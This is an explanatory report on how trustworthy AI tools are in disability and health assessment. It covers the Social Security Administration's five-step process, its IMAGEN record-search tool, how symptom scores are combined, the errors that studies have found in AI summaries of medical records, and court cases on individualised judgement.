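# Trustworthiness of AI tools for disability and health assessment in decisions about individuals

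## How disability decisions are made and where AI tools enter

Disability assessment is how an organisation decides whether a person's health entitles them to, for example, a cash benefit, a package of support, insurance cover, extra time in an exam or a different chair at work. Benefit agencies, insurers, exam boards and employers each carry out these assessments under their own rules. In this report, "claimant" means the person the decision is about, whatever a given scheme calls them. An assessor examines or interviews the claimant and reports on them, and a decision-maker has the authority to grant or refuse the claim. Organisations increasingly use assessment tools between the claimant's first form and the final decision letter. These tools are software or scored instruments that turn information about someone's health or functioning into a score, a summary, a prediction or a draft.

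The US Social Security Administration (SSA) runs one of the largest and best-documented disability benefit schemes. It pays benefits through two programmes: Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), for people with a sufficient work record, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI), for people with little money. SSDI alone supports more than eight million Americans, according to *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program*, a 2026 letter from Ortis, SSA's head of disability adjudication. SSA's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* reports about 2.1 million new disability claims in fiscal year 2025 and an average wait of 226 days for a first decision. The agency wants to cut that wait to 140 days in fiscal year 2027, which largely explains its interest in software.

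### Diagnosis, functioning and eligibility

A hypothetical 53-year-old warehouse worker has a secure diagnosis of multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the insulation around nerves. A benefit agency can learn little of what it needs to know from the diagnosis alone, because some people with the disease work full time for decades while others need a wheelchair within a few years. The worker reports two symptoms, exhaustion by noon and numb fingers. Functional capacity is what a person can do in daily life or work, which here includes how long the worker can stand, how much they can lift and whether they can sort small parts. Legal eligibility is a separate question of whether that capacity meets the criteria set by a legislature, insurer or exam board.

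The World Health Organization's International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF, 2001) provides a common vocabulary for these distinctions. It describes the body's functions and structures, the activities a person can carry out, and their participation in ordinary life, such as holding a job. The WHO classifies diagnoses separately, in its classification of diseases. Because the ICF also takes a person's surroundings into account, it distinguishes capacity (what someone can do in a standard setting) from performance (what they do in their actual setting). A stool and a cooler building might let the warehouse worker keep going until five o'clock even if the disease stayed the same.

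Schemes use different criteria for disability. An employer deciding whether to provide a stool needs to know how the worker manages in one workplace, while SSA pays only for total disability. The same person, with the same medical file, can therefore be entitled to the stool but not the benefit, and both decisions can be correct.

### The five steps

SSA set out its rules in slides for the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026), a workshop it sponsored on how AI may alter the records it receives. Congress defines adults as disabled if a medically determinable physical or mental impairment keeps them from any substantial gainful activity and has lasted or will probably last at least twelve months, or will probably end in death. Examiners in state agencies called Disability Determination Services gather the medical evidence and make the first decision. A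 claimant who loses can ask the state agency to reconsider and can then appeal to a federal administrative law judge. Examiners and judges follow the same five steps for adult claims and stop when one decides the claim.

Step 1 concerns current work. In 2026, earnings of $1,690 a month ($2,830 for blind claimants) count as substantial, and someone who earns that much is not legally disabled, however ill they are. The warehouse worker has stopped working, so the claim moves to step 2.

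At step 2, the examiner decides whether the claimant has a severe impairment, and must first establish that an impairment exists. The impairment must result from an anatomical, physiological or psychological abnormality that accepted clinical or laboratory techniques can show. The examiner needs objective medical evidence, meaning signs or laboratory findings, from an acceptable medical source such as a licensed physician or psychologist. The examiner cannot establish an impairment from a diagnosis, a medical opinion or the claimant's own account of symptoms.

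The warehouse worker's exhaustion could have many causes, some of them not medical, so a report of it does not identify an abnormality. A diagnosis is a clinician's conclusion, and SSA wants the findings that support it, which here are the lesions on an MRI scan and the abnormal reflexes in the neurologist's notes. The rule is hard on people whose illnesses leave few measurable traces, but it governs only whether an impairment exists. Once the scan has established one, the examiner considers all the relevant evidence, including the exhaustion, and judges how consistent the reported symptoms are with the rest of the file. The impairment then counts as severe if it significantly limits basic work activities, and it must also meet the twelve-month test.

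At step 3, the examiner compares the claimant's condition with the Listing of Impairments ("the listings"). This catalogue, arranged by body system, describes conditions that SSA considers serious enough to prevent any gainful activity regardless of age, education or experience. SSA awards benefits if the condition meets or medically equals a listing. It uses the listings only to screen people in, so it does not deny a claim for failing to match one. Multiple sclerosis has its own listing, but the warehouse worker still walks and uses both hands too well to meet it.

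The remaining steps depend on residual functional capacity, the most a claimant can still do in a work setting despite their limitations. The examiner assesses it from the whole record and considers every established impairment, including those too mild to count as severe. Slight hearing loss would not qualify a claimant on its own, but it can rule out jobs for someone who also cannot stand for long. Suppose the examiner finds that the warehouse worker can sit for most of a day, stand for two hours and lift ten pounds.

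Step 4 compares that capacity with the demands of the claimant's past work, either as the claimant did it or as it is generally done across the national economy. A claimant whose own job was unusually heavy can therefore be denied because they could still do the job as it is usually done. Step 5 covers whether the claimant can do other work, given their age, education and work experience. Two people with the same capacity can get opposite decisions, because a thirty-year-old with bookkeeping experience can probably move to a desk job, while a fifty-three-year-old who has lifted boxes since school may well be unable to.

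Children go through a shorter process, in which the examiner compares their functioning with that of children the same age who have no impairments.

### Four kinds of tool

Each of these steps needs different facts, and a tool can be good at supplying some and useless for others. For example, software may reliably find the words "multiple sclerosis" in a file, but a diagnosis alone does not get the claimant past step 2. Sorting tools by what they do is more helpful than sorting them by the technology they use.

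Some tools score an interview. Australia's I-CAN, for example, rates a person's support needs from a structured conversation. Any such tool needs a rule for combining the answers into a score. SSA's five-step process for adults has no such total score.

Other tools find or summarise passages in records. The person who made the record has already made the observations, and the tool affects which parts of the record the decision-maker sees.

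A tool may instead predict a need or an outcome. In its inventory of AI uses, the Social Security Administration (2024) lists Quick Disability Determinations, a model that screens new applications for claims very likely to succeed, so that examiners can take them early. If the model misses a strong claim, the claimant waits in the ordinary queue. Using the same model, unchanged, to pick claims to refuse would be far more dangerous.

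The last kind of tool drafts evidence or reasons. AI scribes draft evidence by writing up a doctor's notes from the recorded consultation. The Social Security Administration's *Limitation on Administrative Expenses*, part of its fiscal 2027 budget request, describes a project in which generative AI helps write the rationales for disability decisions. The agency justifies the project by citing claim backlogs and staff attrition. Its *FY 2027 President's Budget* would provide a further $2.7 million for technology to draft the outcomes of hearings. The agency already had a program called Insight, which scans the text of decisions and alerts adjudicators to possible quality problems. Software that writes an adjudicator's reasons is much closer to the decision than software that, like Insight, checks reasons the adjudicator has written.

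Real products do not always fit into one category. SSA's Vocational Analysis and Assessment Tool speeds up the matching of claimants to jobs. A list of jobs the claimant could supposedly do is very close to an answer at step 5, even though producing it looks like searching.

### IMAGEN

SSA's main tool for searching medical records is Intelligent Medical-Language Analysis Generation, or IMAGEN. According to ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)*, it converts the clinical text in a claimant's health records into data so that adjudicators can more easily find appointments, reports and laboratory results relevant to the claim. In the warehouse worker's file, the useful passages would be the MRI report, the neurologist's examination, enough dated notes to cover twelve months, and perhaps a physiotherapist's line about dropped boxes. An examiner can check any passage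 the software finds by opening the page, but will find it much harder to notice a passage the software missed.

*IT Investment Management* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, gives the fullest public account of how SSA has managed the tool. SSA began the project in October 2017, had spent about $100 million on it by the end of fiscal 2024 and expects to finish in March 2027. According to SSA, IMAGEN helped examiners resolve about 265,000 cases in fiscal 2024. State agencies completed roughly 2.7 million initial claims and reconsiderations that year, so the tool probably helped with about a tenth of them, or fewer if the 265,000 includes reviews of people already receiving benefits.

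It is unclear how much IMAGEN helped. SSA set eight performance measures for the tool. Several counted users and their use of its features, and one compared processing times with and without it. None of the measures GAO describes concerns whether decisions were correct. SSA recorded monthly results for six of the eight measures in 2022, four in 2023 and two in 2024, and it compared processing times for only about a year. It did not estimate the return on investment. GAO was auditing the management of IT spending and did not test whether IMAGEN finds the right passages, so its criticisms are not evidence that the tool works badly.

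No published evaluation appears to fill that gap. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, which describes a federal investment of just under $2 million in IMAGEN and related systems, lists "improve the accuracy of determinations" as an expected benefit. After nine years and $100 million, it is fair to expect a study of accuracy. Such a study would have to compare decisions made with and without the tool against a sound reference judgement, and count the evidence the tool missed.

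SSA plans to add generative AI summaries to IMAGEN during fiscal 2026 and 2027 and to get more examiners using it. The budget request describes software that summarises a case, identifies "the most important details" and links to the underlying medical evidence. The links are a safeguard if examiners follow them. But examiners can read a summary in place of the record, whereas search results direct them to it. The software would also select the important details, which is a large part of an examiner's job. SSA's processing-time figures are for the earlier version of the tool.

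SSA's current list of such projects is on a page titled *Super intelligence at Social Security*. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new name for AI in general, including systems of the kind it has used for more than twenty years.

### What it means for a tool to be trustworthy

A tool is trustworthy for a stated use when the evidence is good enough to justify relying on it for that use, given the consequences of a mistake. The stated use has to specify the claimants, the question, and what the decision-maker does with the output. If examiners use IMAGEN as an index to a file they will read anyway, it needs to be quick and roughly right. If they read its summary instead of the file, there must be evidence that their decisions are at least as sound as they would have been from the whole record. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) similarly aimed to connect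 general guidance on AI with the particulars of how SSDI and SSI work.

Accuracy is part of this, but an accuracy figure only describes how a tool performed on a particular test. Suppose a search tool finds 97 per cent of the relevant passages in a sample of files. If the missing 3 per cent are mostly handwritten notes from small clinics, the tool works much worse for claimants who attend those clinics than the figure suggests. A tool can also be accurate about something the decision does not depend on, such as the diagnosis at step 2.

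User trust is an attitude, and it can be too high or too low. Counts of users and clicks show that examiners have adopted a tool, but they may have done so because it is good or because it saves time. Ortis reports that examiners now clear 13 per cent more cases a week, and people working at that pace have reason to welcome anything that shortens the reading.

Legal compliance is also a separate question from how well a tool performs. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to apply minimum risk-management practices to "high-impact" AI and to stop using a system if they cannot properly mitigate its risks. Such rules make agencies more likely to gather the evidence needed to justify relying on a tool, but they cannot guarantee that the evidence will be good. An agency could complete every required document for a tool that regularly misses what matters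 in files like the warehouse worker's. A tool could also perform very well for its stated use and still be unlawful, for instance because the agency had no right to the data it runs on.

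## Combining symptoms into a score or a summary

Aggregation means combining many observations about a person into one score, category or summary. Every disability scheme has to do this, with or without software, because a claimant's file can run to hundreds of pages and the decision is usually a yes, a no or an amount of money. Aggregation leaves out most of the file, so a decision-maker can rely on the result only if the omitted information would not have changed the decision about that claimant.

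### From answers to an award

Depression questionnaires are a useful example because their arithmetic is simple and researchers have examined it closely. Designers first choose which symptoms to include, and their choices vary widely. The psychologist Eiko Fried compared common rating scales and found that they overlap little and list 52 different symptoms between them, according to Neuroscience News' *The Heterogeneous Nature of Depression*. A claimant troubled mainly by irritability could score high on one scale and low on another on the same day.

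Coding then turns each answer into a number. The Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptoms rates nine areas, such as sleep and concentration, from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe). If a claimant explains that they can read for twenty minutes when the house is quiet, the answer becomes a 2. The score leaves out the time limit and the need for quiet, which an employer or exam board would want to know about.

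The next step is to weight the symptoms, usually equally. Fried and Nesse (2014) tested this practice in *The Impact of Individual Depressive Symptoms on Impairment of Psychosocial Functioning*, using data from 3,703 depressed outpatients in a large US treatment trial. The patients had rated 14 symptoms and, on a scale from 0 to 40, how far depression impaired their work, home life and relationships. A statistical model that weighted all the symptoms equally fitted the data significantly worse than one that let the weights differ. Each step up in sad mood went with 2.27 more points of impairment and each step up in poor concentration with 1.61, compared with 0.01 for waking in the middle of the night and 0.02 for agitation.

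Two hypothetical claimants both score 6 on the questionnaire. One has severe sadness and severe trouble concentrating, and the other wakes every night and is severely agitated. On those weights, the first claimant's predicted impairment is more than eleven points higher on the forty-point scale. *Investigating functional impairment as a mediator* reviews later research that broadly agrees. In that research, fatigue, poor concentration, low mood and loss of pleasure were more closely tied to impairment than sleep or weight changes were.

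Better weights would improve the total for the average patient but would not be enough to decide an individual claim, since the 14 symptoms, together with age and sex, explained only 41 per cent of the variation in impairment. Patients also rated both their symptoms and their impairment themselves, which tends to make the two look more closely related than they are. A weight also reflects a symptom's average effect, and broken sleep, for example, may make little difference to most people but force a bus driver to give up the job.

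The total score on the same questionnaire is the sum of the ratings for nine areas. For sleep, appetite and weight, and physical restlessness or slowness, only the highest rating within the area counts. Someone who lies awake until two and wakes for good at five therefore gets the same sleep rating as someone with only one of those problems. The total also doesn't show which areas contributed to it.

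Finally, the total is converted into a category or a sum of money. On Fried and Nesse's impairment scale, a score above 20 suggests at least moderately severe impairment, so scores of 21 and 40 fall in the same category, while 19 and 21 fall in different ones. A category based on symptoms may also be a poor guide to daily functioning. *Remission of symptoms is not equal to functional recovery* describes patients whose depression scores had fallen to the level that counts as remission but whose daily functioning had improved little.

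SSA's last step is unusually coarse, because severity beyond the qualifying line doesn't change the payment. According to SSA's slides for the National Academies workshop, past earnings determine the amount of an SSDI payment and total income determines the amount of an SSI payment. In a scheme that sets a support budget from a score, each point affects the budget, so a small coding error that would make no difference within a broad category changes what the claimant receives.

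### Sums, and rules where one severe problem is enough

Most scored instruments combine their items with some version of a weighted sum:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x*₁ is the coded answer to the first item, *w*₁ is its weight, and so on for all *n* items. The claimant qualifies if *S* reaches a cut-off. This scoring is compensatory, meaning that a mild problem in one area can offset a severe one in another by keeping the total down. A non-compensatory rule does not allow this. The simplest such rule uses only the worst rating.

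Whether to add up a person's limitations or go by the most severe one depends on the question. A person can do a job only if their weakest necessary ability is good enough. The warehouse worker from the previous section, who has multiple sclerosis and numb fingers, cannot do a job sorting small parts, however well they can see, hear and walk. Adding is often correct for working out how much help someone needs. A person who needs half an hour's help with each of six daily tasks needs three hours in total, even though no single task is a serious problem. Designers of interview tools for support needs, such as Australia's I-CAN, face the same choice.

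The Social Security Administration's rule for children is an example of a non-compensatory rule. If a child's condition does not meet or medically equal a listing, the examiner can still find that it "functionally equals" one. *Functional equivalence for children*, a federal regulation, divides a child's functioning into six domains: acquiring and using information, attending to and completing tasks, relating to others, moving about and handling objects, self-care, and health and physical well-being. A child qualifies with a "marked" limitation in two domains or an "extreme" limitation in one, if the condition also lasts long enough. A marked limitation interferes seriously with the child's ability to start, sustain or complete activities independently, and an extreme one interferes very seriously.

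SSA assigns no points, but as an illustration, one could score no limitation as 0, mild as 1, marked as 2 and extreme as 3, then add up the scores for the six domains.

| Child's limitations | Simple sum | Qualifies under SSA's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| One extreme, no others | 3 | Yes |
| Two marked, no others | 4 | Yes |
| Six mild | 6 | No |
| One marked, five mild | 7 | No |

No cut-off on this sum can reproduce the rule, because the two children who do not qualify have higher totals than the two who do. An agency with a cut-off of 3 would award benefits to a child with three mild limitations, and one with a cut-off of 5 would refuse a child with one extreme limitation.

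The problem is the point values, though, not addition itself. A sum matches SSA's rule exactly if a mild limitation gets 0 points, a marked one 1 and an extreme one 2, with the cut-off at 2. If mild limitations keep their 1 point, a marked one has to be worth more than five. Otherwise, one marked and five mild limitations would score at least as much as two marked ones. Adding up scores of 1, 2 and 3 for mild, marked and extreme limitations implies that three mild limitations are as disabling as one extreme limitation, even if the scores were chosen only for convenience. Someone ought to defend that claim before building it into software.

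SSA's rule also loses information. A child with moderate limitations in all six domains may have a harder life than one with marked limitations in two, but does not qualify by this route. The regulation reduces this problem by requiring examiners to consider the "interactive and cumulative effects" of every impairment within a domain, so several lesser difficulties with attention can add up to a marked limitation there. Examiners must also count an impairment in every domain it affects, but limitations in different domains are not added together. The Social Security Administration's *Section II, Functional Equivalence* (2023) instructs examiners to tick only one box in each domain for the child's overall degree of limitation, and those boxes decide the outcome.

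The result therefore depends heavily on how the examiner fills in each box. A valid score between two and three standard deviations below the mean on a comprehensive test of the domain indicates a marked limitation, if the child's daily functioning is consistent with it. On an IQ test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that range is roughly 55 to 70. A score three or more standard deviations below the mean indicates an extreme limitation. But the regulation forbids examiners to rely on any test score alone. It gives the example of a child with a qualifying IQ score who has learned to drive, shops independently and reads near the expected grade level, and who therefore may not have a marked limitation. Another child with a slightly higher score may have one if they function far worse at school and at home.

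That safeguard matters because rules that depend on a single rating are more vulnerable to random error than sums are. Suppose an assessor has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rating any one domain as extreme, and the mistakes are independent. Across six domains, the chance of at least one false "extreme" is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. In a sum, random errors partly cancel. If nine items measure the same thing with independent errors of equal size, the typical error in their average is a third (one over the square root of nine) of the error in a single item. This is a serious argument for scores, and so is consistency. The same coded answers always produce the same total, and a claimant can check the sum. Neither advantage shows that a fixed formula judges better than an experienced assessor.

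Averaging cannot remove an error that all the items share. If the assessor interviews the claimant on a good day, all nine answers will be too mild, and so will the average. Averaging also doesn't help if the items measure different things, because the differences between them are then information about the claimant, which averaging discards along with the noise.

### What group findings imply for one claimant

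People with the same diagnosis can have very different symptoms. Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression is not a consistent syndrome*, treated each symptom as present or absent and found 1,030 distinct combinations among the same 3,703 outpatients. Of these combinations, 501 occurred in only one patient each, and the most common accounted for only 1.8 per cent of patients. Taking overall severity into account did not reduce the variety.

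The figure partly reflects the length of the list. The diagnostic manual requires at least five of nine symptoms, one of which must be low mood or loss of interest. If each of the nine is a plain yes or no, only 227 combinations meet the requirement. But four of the nine combine different problems, such as sleeping too little or too much, and feeling worthless or guilty. Counting these separately raises the number to 1,497, according to Fried and Nesse's 2014 paper. Two profiles also count as different even if they differ in only one symptom out of a dozen.

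Spiller, Duek and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations* (2024), looked instead at how common each combination of symptoms was, using data on 155,474 people with symptoms of depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or schizophrenia. A few combinations were very common and most were rare. *The many faces of mental disorders*, a National Elf Service commentary, reports that 55.4 per cent of people in the depression data, which came from a nine-item questionnaire, had one of the ten most common combinations. It also argues that Fried and Nesse's conclusion was too strong, partly because a questionnaire is not the disorder it measures.

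The two findings are compatible. A tool built around the typical patient may work tolerably for benefit claimants with common symptom profiles, but a large minority of claimants will have uncommon ones. An assessor who knows only a claimant's diagnosis or total score does not know which symptoms the claimant has. The total may still be right about overall severity, and a claimant with a rare profile is not necessarily more disabled than one with a common profile. Both studies counted symptoms, and neither measured what people could do at work.

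A different problem arises when a tool relies on relationships between symptoms, because a relationship found across a group may not hold within one person. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) illustrates this with typing. Across a group, faster typists make fewer mistakes because they are more experienced, but any one typist who speeds up makes more. A manager who told a slow typist to type faster to reduce errors would be confusing the two patterns.

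Fisher and his co-authors checked for this kind of mismatch in six existing datasets. In one, 78 people, some with anxiety or depression and some healthy, rated their feelings four times a day for thirty days. The researchers calculated how closely low mood and loss of pleasure went together across people at a given moment, and within each person over the month. The average correlation was 0.75 across people (1 would be a perfect match) and 0.47 within individuals. The correlation within individuals varied so much that in some people the two symptoms rose and fell almost together, while in others they were barely related. Mixing healthy and ill participants probably inflated the correlation across people, so the gap may be smaller among claimants. In four of the study's nine comparisons, the average correlations at the two levels roughly agreed, though individuals always varied widely around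 the average.

Group data remain the right evidence for some questions. An agency that wants to know which of ten thousand applicants are likely to need support is comparing people with each other, so it needs patterns across people. Even then, applied science offers probabilities rather than guarantees, according to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *G2i Knowledge Brief* (2017). Other questions are about change within a person, such as whether a claimant's concentration would return if their mood lifted, or whether shorter shifts would let them keep working. Answering these takes repeated observations of that claimant, or at least dated notes from people who have seen them over time.

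### Good days and bad days

Aggregation can also hide variation over time. Suppose the warehouse worker can stand for three hours on three days of the working week and for half an hour on the other two. The average is two hours a day. An assessor who writes "can stand for two hours" gives a figure that matches none of those days and hides the fact an employer would care about most, that the worker cannot do the job on two days out of five.

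The childhood regulation handles this problem better than a plain average would. In the domain of health and physical well-being, an examiner may find a marked limitation if the child has flare-ups on average three times a year, each lasting two weeks or more, with significant documented symptoms or signs. If a child had six weeks of flare-ups, the minimum under this rule, and those weeks scored 3 on the coding used above while the other forty-six scored 0, the yearly average would be about 0.35. The average would wrongly rank this child as less limited than one with a constant mild problem, who would average 1. The regulation also allows for shorter flare-ups that come more often, and for longer ones that come less often, if the overall effect is equally severe.

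An assessment tool can keep this information by recording how often bad periods come, how long they last and what the person can do during them. This takes three fields instead of the single field used for an average. It also requires evidence spread over time, which usually means a long medical record.

### Summaries of long records

A language model that summarises a medical record also aggregates findings. It rewords the notes it is given, gives some findings a paragraph and omits others, and combines what it keeps into a page that gives the reader an impression of how ill the person is. Unlike with a questionnaire, nobody has stated the weights. They result from the model's training and instructions, and a change to either can alter them. A claimant cannot recompute a summary the way they can a questionnaire total.

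Some of the selection happens before the model processes any text. Epic, whose software many US hospitals use for their records, offers a summary tool that by default selects recent notes and handles at most 24,000 characters (about 4,000 words) or 30 notes, according to a trial registration copied by Syfrah. The limit may suit a doctor about to see a patient, but SSA needs evidence covering at least twelve months, and a summary of recent notes could miss the visit at which a claimant's symptoms began.

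Doctors who check AI summaries most often report missing information. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, asked ten physicians to comment on 147 summaries from an Epic tool. The physicians noted missing information 46 times and invented or erroneous information 5 times. One summary left out that a patient was being considered for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes mentioned it. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could take in very little text, which explains some of the omissions but not the one about the transplant. In a later Stanford trial of AI summaries of hospital stays, reported by TechTarget in 2026, physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries and found omissions in 25 per cent, inaccuracies in 20 per cent and inventions in 2 per cent. They judged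 that about 88 per cent had no potential to harm a patient's treatment.

These counts are probably too low, since missing facts are hard to notice. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built a detector for omissions. They trained it on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from the notes doctors carry into their own summaries. It flags highly ranked sentences whose content is missing from an AI summary. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them confirmed. When a language model ranked the sentences instead, the average was 3.3. The number of omissions found depends on how hard someone looks. A short summary has to leave things out, and newer models may do better, but a report that doctors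 noticed few omissions is weak evidence that there were few.

Other errors distort facts that the summary does include. One of Kahl's physicians noticed that a heart valve narrowing was severe in the cardiology note but moderate in the summary. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, list an examination reported as positive when it was negative. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe ChatEHR, a system that lets Stanford's clinicians ask questions about a patient's whole record. An automated check of 719 summaries found an average of 1.60 statements per summary that contradicted the record and 0.73 that had no support in it. In an earlier sample, the errors mostly involved the order of events, numerical values, who had done what, and plans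 of care that the model had wrongly inferred. Mistakes about dates matter more in a benefit claim than they might on a ward, because a wrong year can make a lasting impairment look like a short one.

Automated checks of AI summaries need human review. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) tested timelines built from long mental health records. A language model acting as judge flagged 262 errors in 52 summaries, and human reviewers upheld 39 of them. A high score can also mislead. The 103 summaries in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) averaged 0.992 out of 1 on a measure of factual support, but the researchers found subtle errors such as wrong dates. Measures of this kind test whether the statements in a summary are true, so a summary consisting of one true sentence would get full marks despite its omissions.

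The subtlest errors in a summary are those worded as possibilities. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) added an unsupported, tentatively phrased diagnosis to hospital records and had language models summarise them. The main model repeated the diagnosis in about 25 per cent of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16 per cent when it rarely does. It nearly always kept the tentative phrasing, and standard quality scores did not reflect the change. The exact rates are uncertain, because a clinician who reviewed 24 of the insertions thought only 14 were truly unsupported. Even so, a disability examiner who read such a summary would be weighing a possibility that no doctor had raised.

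But without a summary, a tired person with too little time often has to read the whole file. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) had family doctors and GPT-4 summarise 70 simulated patient records in about 100 words each. Other doctors then rated the summaries without being told who had written them, although they guessed correctly nearly 90 per cent of the time. They rated the doctors' summaries slightly higher overall, at 7.39 against 7.00 out of 10. They found the AI summaries more cluttered, but about as accurate, more consistent and less likely to omit important information. The doctors who wrote summaries took a median of seven minutes just to read a record covering ten appointments. At that rate, a file covering two hundred appointments would take more than two hours to read.

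Software could help claimants most when their files are long. Shah and colleagues describe a biopsy that remained undiagnosed after almost 70 laboratory stains. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another institution, which led the specialists to a definite answer. Software that reads the whole file could similarly help a claimant whose only good evidence is on page 600.

None of these studies used disability claim files or measured whether a summary changed a benefits decision. They show which errors to test for, but an agency would have to find out how often these errors occur in its own files and whether examiners catch them.

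### What a tool counts as disability

Judging that a summary is missing a fact requires a view of what the summary should include. *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) describes how a tool for reviewing benefits evidence would differ under three models of disability. The medical model treats disability as a condition of the body or mind, so its tool would search records for diagnoses and impairments. The social model attributes disability to the barriers society puts in people's way, so its tool would look for functional limitations and obstacles in the person's surroundings. The relational model holds that disability arises between a person, other people and their environment, so its tool would look for documented support needs. These designs are thought experiments, so they show that the definition of disability can change a tool's output, but not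 by how much.

The first tool would return the brain lesions and abnormal reflexes from the warehouse worker's file. The second might return the heat in the building and the lack of a stool, and the third might return the fact that a sister now does the shopping. All three could be accurate and still give a decision-maker different ideas of the claim.

SSA's process needs more than one of these accounts. Step 2 depends on signs and laboratory findings, which suits a medical tool. Steps 4 and 5 depend on what the claimant can still do, and a summary full of diagnoses may contain almost nothing about that. Checking for omissions may not solve this. Lin's detector learned what is important from summaries written by hospital doctors, so it might rank a physiotherapist's remark about dropped boxes low even if the remark matters a great deal at step 5. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports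 that AI scribes most often leave out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and the symptoms patients report, so some of this information may never reach the record.

An agency can at least put its definition in writing. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that summarizes heart failure patients' records using a fixed list of items and links key details to the source notes. In a small pilot, physicians who relied on its summaries often finished their chart reviews faster without losing accuracy. A list for disability claims might include standing, lifting, use of the hands, help from other people, and the frequency and length of bad periods. Any item not covered in the record could be marked "nothing found". Claimants and their doctors could then object to the list or send in the missing evidence.

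## What individualised judgement requires

A summary that covers every item on such a list determines only what the decision-maker sees. Individualised judgement also concerns how they use it. They must base the decision on the claimant's own evidence and be able to depart from the general rule when that evidence calls for it. Courts, regulators and campaigners all ask for something like this, but they often mean different things.

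### Three demands

The weakest requirement is that the decision uses evidence about the individual claimant. Almost any tool meets this, because a program that takes in someone's age, diagnosis and walking distance uses evidence about that person even if it ignores the rest of the file. A stronger requirement is that the decision-maker considers all the relevant evidence they can reasonably get, including evidence that doesn't fit any box on the form. The last requirement is that someone has the power to depart from the general rule when it gives the wrong result for this claimant.

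A tool can use all the relevant evidence and still leave nobody with the power to depart from its result. Suppose an agency uses software to set the warehouse worker's weekly hours of help at home. The software uses every relevant fact in the file, including a physiotherapist's note that the worker's legs give way in hot weather. It adds two hours a week for this, the average extra help that heat-sensitive people with multiple sclerosis have needed. It also takes account of the worker's top-floor flat, but adds no hours for it because top-floor flats have made no difference on average. An assessor who visits in July finds the flat unbearable and thinks the worker needs ten extra hours. If the agency's rules let nobody change the total, the worker gets eight hours a week less than the assessor thinks they need.

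The opposite failure is just as possible. An official with complete freedom to depart from the rules may never open the file.

### A grid of jobs

In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court considered a general rule for step 5 of the Social Security disability process, which determines whether a claimant can do other work. Until 1978 the government relied on vocational experts, who testified about suitable jobs at individual hearings. Critics complained that the experts treated similar claimants differently. The government replaced much of this testimony with a published grid that sorts claimants by physical ability, age, education and work experience. The grid gives a fixed answer for each combination on whether enough suitable jobs exist in the national economy, and if they do, the claimant is not disabled.

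Carmen Campbell was a 52-year-old former hotel maid with a back condition and high blood pressure. An administrative law judge decided she could still do "light work", which involves lifting up to 20 pounds at a time and often lifting 10. He looked up her age, limited schooling and unskilled background in the grid, found that jobs existed for someone with those characteristics, and refused her claim. An appeals court reversed the refusal because nobody had named a specific job she could do.

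The Supreme Court sided with the government, separating two questions that the appeals court had treated as one. The judge had to establish Campbell's abilities from evidence at a hearing, but an agency could settle once, by regulation, which jobs exist in the national economy, because the answer is the same for every claimant. The Court also relied on the grid's own limits. The regulations allowed judges to use it only where it accurately described a claimant's abilities, barred them from applying the age bands mechanically in borderline cases, and let claimants offer evidence that the grid did not fit them.

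Justice Brennan agreed that the grid was lawful but criticised how the judge at the hearing had concluded that Campbell could do light work. One doctor had written, without explanation, that Campbell could return to "light-duty work", and another that she could lift no more than ten pounds. The judge dismissed the second report as baseless. Campbell told him several times that she could not lift things, but he never asked how much she could lift or how she did her shopping. Justice Marshall, who also accepted the grid, wrote that Campbell would have qualified under it if she had shown that she could not do light work.

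The government later found her disabled from January 1981, partly because of severe emotional complications that the judge had not explored. The judge had the power to exercise individual judgement under the grid but did not. A modern tool could also fail to establish the facts about a claimant. If software wrongly extracts "can lift 20 pounds" from a file, the claimant may lose even if the rule applied afterwards is sound.

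### A list with nothing after it

Seven years later, in *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), the Court struck down the government's test for children's SSI claims by seven votes to two. The law then entitled a child to benefits if the child's impairment was of "comparable severity" to one that would disable an adult. Examiners compared the child's medical findings with the listings and refused any child whose findings neither matched a listing nor equalled the most similar one. Children had no further assessment after this point, whereas adults who failed here went on to steps 4 and 5, where about a quarter of adult claimants qualified.

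Brian Zebley had congenital brain damage, an intellectual disability, delayed development, eye problems and musculoskeletal problems, but he did not qualify for benefits. The rules did not let examiners find a condition equal to a listing because of its overall effect on functioning. A child who narrowly missed the listing for impaired growth and had an IQ just above the cut-off in another listing therefore did not qualify, however badly the two problems together affected daily life. Some children whom the agency had refused received benefits at eighteen for the same impairment.

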